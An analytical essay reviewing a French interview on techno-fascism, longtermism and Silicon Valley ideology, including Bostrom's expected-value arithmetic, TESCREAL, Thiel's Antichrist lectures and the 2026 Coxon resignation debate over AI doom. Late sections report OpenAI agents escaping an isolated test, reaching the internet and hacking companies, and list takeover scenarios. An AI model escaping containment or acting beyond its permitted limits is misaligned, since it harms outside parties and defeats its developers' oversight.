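Longtermists hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. They reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what we do now can affect whether they live and how well. Many therefore focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

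Bostrom gave the best-known calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, so the expected gain is:

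10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom argues that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, a reduction in existential risk too small to detect is worth a hundred million lives. He considers this figure of 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out space colonies and digital minds.

The arithmetic is correct, so any objection has to be to its inputs. The sum counts a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers reject. It also multiplies a huge number by a tiny probability, and nobody can measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ or be sure that a given project lowers the risk instead of raising it. Taken literally, this reasoning lets any sufficiently vast promise outweigh any certain good. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Brennan says people in the movement generally treat it as a paradox to escape, not as advice.

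Neither Hadjadji nor Tesquet makes any of these objections. The closest comment in the interview is about venture capital. Tesquet says an investor backs a hundred ideas knowing that ninety-nine will fail, because the last may make an immense fortune and perhaps save humanity. He calls this an asymmetrical bet and "fundamentally eschatological", meaning concerned with the end of the world.

The venture capitalist's reasoning closely resembles Bostrom's calculation, since both multiply a small chance by an enormous stake, but the practical advice is nearly the opposite. An investor can lose money on ninety-nine start-ups and still fund a hundredth, but nobody can try again after an extinction. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures should therefore be very reluctant to develop a dangerous technology the way investors fund start-ups.

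### Do they form one family?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, make the fullest argument for treating all these ideas as one family. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The rationalists, a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to improve their reasoning, while effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and find in them the same promise of a technological utopia. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, summarises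 Torres's view that the bundle is dangerous mainly because very rich and influential people have taken it up. Midlane (2025), who also interviewed Torres, stresses the pessimism underlying these ideas in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*. This pessimism is close to the sense of decline that Tesquet finds.

Hadjadji and Tesquet don't use the acronym in their interview, and their criticisms of transhumanism don't depend on it. But a reader who groups Bostrom with Yarvin needs some argument of this kind.

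The history gives this some support. Bostrom helped to found organised transhumanism and later made longtermism's best-known calculation. Thiel was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2022 Musk called *What We Owe the Future*, a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill, "a close match for my philosophy".

Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, partly agrees with this critique. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

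But people can share premises without sharing a programme, and Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Many people in the industry have never heard of any of these ideologies.

Torres also argues that longtermists will sacrifice living people for a distant paradise, and asks what is off the table "if the ends can justify the means, and the end is paradise". Brennan replies that large funders in the movement split their money between present and future people, and that some of those who work on preventing pandemics also give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. Brennan adds that the people most worried about AI expect it within decades and think the danger considerable, so they don't need a one-in-a-billion chance to justify their work.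 Concern for future people is also ordinary in other fields, such as climate policy, which makes little sense without it.

Most of this is a persuasive account of what longtermists do. But Brennan goes too far in saying that the disagreement is really about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely can still conclude that it matters more than malaria if they count 10¹⁶ future lives, but not if they count only people alive now. Bostrom published that calculation as an argument about what to prioritise, so Torres can fairly criticise it as one.

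### The people who want to slow AI down

Longtermism and accelerationism are related movements, and their sharpest disagreement is over AI policy. Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to build a superhuman AI that won't wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite halt to the research. Other longtermists would settle for slower development or better safety work. In his manifesto's section on "the enemy", Andreessen describes a campaign of demoralisation conducted under various names, and lists "existential risk" first.

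Thiel goes further and describes the enemy in religious terms. He told the *New York Times* in June 2025 that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon, existential risk and the need to regulate. That autumn he gave private lectures on the subject in San Francisco. In recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and he gave Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. Charlton (2026), in *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres*, follows the lectures from San Francisco to Rome and reports that Thiel's Apocalypse takes the form of a world state that regulates. This worry is serious, because a government strong enough to stop AI everywhere could do a great many other things. Charlton replies that Thiel is building the tools of the order he says he fears.

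The American government has sided with the accelerationists. Regnauld opens his book with Vice-President J.D. Vance telling world leaders at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that AI was an opportunity, and attacking Europe's digital rules for holding it back.

Hadjadji and Tesquet don't draw this distinction in the interview. Tesquet, who thinks Thiel's investments matter more than his lectures, doesn't discuss whom Thiel was attacking. This is unfortunate, because their test for the techno-fascist coalition would have settled the matter. They say that common enemies rather than common principles hold it together. Thiel's list of enemies includes Yudkowsky and Thunberg, whom Hadjadji names as one of Trump's enemies. By that test, longtermists who want to restrain AI are outside the coalition, even if they share many favorite novels with its members.

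Some longtermists are harder to place. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in the hope of making its work safer. This helped a company that went on to lead the AI race. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he runs a company that builds it. In Spectre's *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*, the sociologist Ugo Palheta interviews the authors and calls their subject a "constellation", a word that suits these people better than "family".

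Bostrom's writing on surveillance gives its critics a better reason to distrust him than his supposed kinship with Yarvin does. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers what humanity would have to do if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation. One possibility he describes is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously, backed by effective global governance. He presents it as a last resort with grave dangers of its own. Even so, the system would be far larger than anything in *À la trace*, and the emergency used to justify it might never end.

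Regnauld does single out the people who want a halt, but his objections are different. He criticises opponents of AI who call only for a moratorium and don't challenge the capitalist order that plans and finances the technology. He regards them as possible allies with whom he disagrees, which is more accurate than treating them as part of the same enemy.

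## If talk of AI salvation and doom serves business interests, does that make it false?

Hadjadji and Tesquet agree that the investors in their book profit from what they preach, but disagree about how much the preaching matters. Hadjadji treats it mostly as cover for business, while Tesquet thinks the beliefs and the business are one project, at least for Thiel. Neither was talking about warnings that AI might kill everyone, but other French writers applied similar reasoning to those warnings in the autumn of 2026, and at least one concluded that the warnings were false.

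### A veil or a programme

Hadjadji says Thiel draws attention away from a strategy of financial conquest when he talks about politics in biblical terms. She thinks he wants to advance the companies he has invested in, starting with Palantir. She also thinks Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft want a share of the American defence budget, and that here, as so often, "ideology serves as a veil".

She overstates the point when she calls defence these companies' main source of growth. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, and Amazon and Microsoft rely on shopping, software and cloud computing. Verdier raised a different difficulty, that the ideology works because it mobilises large numbers of people. An idea that influences voters has effects whatever its author's reasons for spreading it.

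Tesquet says that Thiel never separates his investments from his politics. One example is the Thiel Fellowship, which offers students $100,000 to leave university and start a company. Tesquet sees it as a way to escape politics by making the start-up the place where politics happens. He finds the same logic in Thiel's support for Vance, and connects both the fellowship and that support to Schmitt's view of politics as the naming of enemies.

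It is hard to decide which investments count when reading a portfolio this way. A note to the interview lists Facebook, Lyft and Airbnb among the successes that Andreessen Horowitz shared with Thiel's circle of former PayPal colleagues, and it is hard to connect a taxi app to any doctrine. Anyone who counts Palantir and the uranium investment but leaves out Lyft will find a doctrine only because of that selection. Investments that made no commercial sense would be better evidence. Thiel's donations to the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build floating communities outside the control of any state, are a good candidate, since he could hardly have expected a return on them.

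Thiel could be motivated by both profit and doctrine. The two explanations would lead us to expect different behavior only when profit and doctrine conflict, and for him they have mostly favored the same choices.

### Venture capital and the apocalypse

Tesquet links belief and money by comparing venture capital to the apocalypse. He defines the apocalypse as what lies "between time and its end", and says this is also a good definition of venture capital, in which one enormous win has to pay for ninety-nine failures.

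Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of a hundred companies. Ninety-nine go bankrupt and the last returns three hundred times the investment, so the fund turns $100 million into $300 million. Because the fund can lose no more than its stake in any one company, its managers have good reason to prefer a wild idea to a safe one.

Tesquet adds that if everything fails, there is still the bunker Thiel had built in New Zealand. He concludes that these people practise the apocalypse as "an economic model and political horizon".

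Some details are questionable. Tesquet presents his definition of "apocalypse" as the etymological one, but the Greek word means an unveiling, as the authors explain when they discuss their title. His phrase is much closer to one the philosopher Giorgio Agamben uses for messianic time, which Agamben contrasts with the apocalypse. Thiel's bunker is also doubtful. He owns property in New Zealand, but in 2022 the authorities there refused him permission for a large lodge set partly into a hillside.

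The economic point still holds. An investor in an AI company can lose only the money invested, but if the company loses control of a dangerous system, people who never owned a share will suffer too. An investor can therefore fully believe in the risk and still have a reason to take it. This makes the profit motive a reason to worry more about AI. The argument applies best to disasters that a rich person could expect to survive, since no bunker would help against human extinction.

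### Opportunists and structures

Missika thinks most technology executives joined Trump out of pragmatism, and he predicted they would adapt again if the Democrats won fair midterm elections in 2026.

Tesquet replied that nationalists such as Steve Bannon expect the same, because people who have changed sides once can do it again. Besides Thiel, he made an exception for investors such as David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, whom the nationalists see as lasting allies.

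This concedes most of Missika's point. But his prediction is a weak test of belief, because even a convinced enemy of democracy who sells software to the government has reason to be polite to a Democratic Congress. The objection is stronger against the book's subtitle, which says that techno-fascists have taken power. If most of the industry's leaders merely went along, the techno-fascists are a small group with unusually good access to government.

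The anonymous Points d'ancrage post makes the opposite complaint, that naming villains at all hides the structure of capitalism. It argues that bankers who deplore Musk's antics profit from trading algorithms, and that pension funds, insurers and governments sort people by computer without needing Thiel's fantasies. It calls the underlying process "tokenisation", the conversion of everything into units that computers can count and markets can trade. It also lists "aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, among the respectable versions of this process.

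Hadjadji and Tesquet don't mention the post in their interview, which appeared three months later. They could fairly reply that journalists investigate people and contracts because voters and courts can do something about those, but not about tokenisation. The structural argument also doesn't establish whether the dangers of AI are real. "Aligned" AI may well be good for business, but that doesn't make it less safe.

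### The Coxon dispute

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that his posts accusing both companies of gambling with humanity's future had tens of millions of views within hours. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted by the news agency AFP in Noovo Info's *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»*, 2026).

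Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI exterminating humanity within ten years at more than 10%. In *Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité* (2026), the French site Developpez.com reported both his estimate and Coxon's claim that senior people at the labs voice their fears in private and soften them in public.

Several French journalists thought the AI industry was promoting its own product. Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, described a week of "media panic" that delighted the industry. He had already written a book on why Silicon Valley, in the words of its subtitle, "sells us the apocalypse". Jordan Servan, in Begeek's *Le risque d’une IA hors de contrôle inquiète Anthropic* (2026), pointed to the timing, since Anthropic was possibly weeks away from a stock-market listing. Benoit (2026), in *IA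 : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, argued that a deliberately vague "existential risk" attracts investors, lets the big companies write the rules and makes people forget energy use and threatened jobs.

All of this could be true and AI could still be dangerous. Companies that sell fire alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. A speaker's interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, and to be careful with a figure like Hubinger's, which is a personal judgement and not a measurement. But it isn't evidence that the figure is too high.

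Clément Pouré went further in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published by the French trade-union magazine NVO. He wrote that belief in AI doom helps technology companies influence regulation, and that researchers have "tirelessly refuted" it. The second claim, which bears on whether AI is dangerous, is too strong. Researchers can find flaws in a particular argument for extinction or give reasons to think extinction unlikely, but they can't refute a warning about the next ten years in advance. Some researchers, including Hubinger, are giving that warning themselves.

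The marketing explanation also lumps together people whose interests differ. Benoit's examples include engineers who resign, bosses who ask for safeguards and billionaires who quote the Apocalypse. Thiel quotes it to attack people who want safeguards, while Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company. If fear were mainly advertising, executives would probably exaggerate it in public, but Coxon says they play it down. He is only one witness, and Hubinger's public estimate doesn't fit his account very well. Still, a company about to sell shares would normally want its staff to talk less about the end of the world.

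Rob Grams took a different view in Frustration Magazine's *L’IA va-t-elle vraiment « tous nous tuer » ?* (2026). The magazine, which describes itself as covering the class war, is not friendly to the industry. Grams thought Coxon's statement sensationalist because Coxon never explained how or why AI would kill everyone, and he warned that this kind of publicity has harmful effects. But he accepted that developers could lose control of AI. His best example was from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a supposedly isolated test, connected to the internet and hacked several companies. His other example was that Musk's chatbot Grok gave more left-wing answers after its developers had tried to make it less progressive. This is weaker evidence because it shows clumsy engineering more than a loss of control.

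Grams considered it a stretch to go from such cases to the end of humanity within a few years. He was most interested in Coxon's description of a race, which he compared to a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might be safer if they all slowed down, but one that slows down alone gives a rival the lead, so they all keep going. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe nobody else would act responsibly. This explains why people might sincerely warn about a technology while building it.

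Tesquet does not appear to have taken a public position on Coxon's warning. His interview with Hadjadji came out eight months earlier and doesn't cover whether AI systems could escape human control.

### What a break-in and a resignation can show

The behavior of AI systems is more useful evidence about the danger itself, and the best example in this dispute is the July break-in that Frustration Magazine described. It counts against the view that talk of danger is only a sales technique, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated and the companies they hacked had no reason to help it advertise. Still, a company that sells capable agents may not mind customers learning how capable they are.

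The break-in shows that agents can do damage outside the limits their developers set. That is a central step in many arguments for catastrophe, but it doesn't show that agents could go on to kill everyone. Grams also lists worse outcomes, including a superintelligence seizing power grids or financial markets, massive cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, but he wrote in September that these were still theoretical.

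Coxon's resignation is a different kind of evidence, because it involved a sacrifice. If warnings about AI were only a cover for seeking contracts and capital, one wouldn't expect a researcher to quit his job to issue one. It is hard to tell how much he sacrificed, though, since he also gained an enormous audience and could presumably find other work.

Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about the companies he left, which he says are still racing. Their executives may not believe the warnings, or they may believe them but fear a careless rival even more, as he thinks Anthropic's executives do.

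So there is fairly good reason to think that Coxon means what he says, and less reason to think he is right, though he has seen more of the work inside these companies than most people have. This doesn't affect Hadjadji's original claim, because Coxon's actions aren't evidence of why Thiel lectures about the Antichrist.

### Data centres, owners and the last two pages

Hadjadji's proposals don't depend on whether AI could kill everyone. The book ends with two pages on local solidarity and empathy. Verdier liked them and regretted that there were only two, but wondered whether solidarity and empathy were enough for a geopolitical contest of power. Missika joked that the remedies would be the next book.

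Hadjadji answered that people should look past the metaphysics to what these companies will leave behind, which she expects to be ever larger data centres, unlimited extraction of resources and privatised infrastructure. She wants the left to oppose these things much more openly. She argues, for example, that when a data centre opens in the United States, electricity prices rise and households pay for it. This does happen where supply is tight, but the claim is too general, because a large new customer can also help share a grid's fixed costs. Unlike transhumanism, higher bills are also a grievance that people can take to a town council.

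Verdier disagreed about what to criticise, saying that he avoids a political analysis of AI and would rather concentrate on its owners, because the technology isn't the problem. When Hadjadji objected that a handful of companies produce most AI, he replied that this was his point, since the world could have had open-source models, public research and public infrastructure instead. Hadjadji accepted that nobody was going to stop the researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, or attempts to build local AI. But she said the left must give up the hope, which some Marxists kept alive, that technology will emancipate people.

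Verdier is right that ownership decides who profits and what companies build AI to do. But the July break-in suggests that ownership isn't the whole problem. A public laboratory can fail to isolate a test as easily as a private one, and nobody can recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it. Public ownership might remove the commercial pressure to hurry, but governments race one another too. Hadjadji's campaign against data centres could slow the development of AI whoever owned it. Coxon would welcome that, though she gives different reasons for wanting a slowdown.

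The authors expect little from European regulation of AI. In the interview they call the EU's AI Act "almost harmless" and say that nobody uses it. This was a little unfair in January 2026, because the European Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models only began that August. The Act is also the European law that comes closest to addressing Coxon's worry, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among them.

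Tesquet and Hadjadji think somewhat better of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission used it to fine X €120 million in December 2025, and Musk wrote that month that the EU "should be abolished". Tesquet and Hadjadji suspect the two are connected. Hadjadji also sees French campaign-finance law as a real obstacle, because it prevents a French billionaire from paying for a candidate's rise as Thiel did for Vance.

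Even with rules and local opposition, the left would still have no vision of the future of its own to offer, and Hadjadji calls rebuilding one a priority. Missika thinks the left has used up its programme. Its nineteenth-century utopia, the welfare state, now exists, and he reckons 90% of what the left says today is about defending it. Hadjadji replied that the task now is to define a post-capitalism and a practical way of getting there, though she admitted that few people have started.
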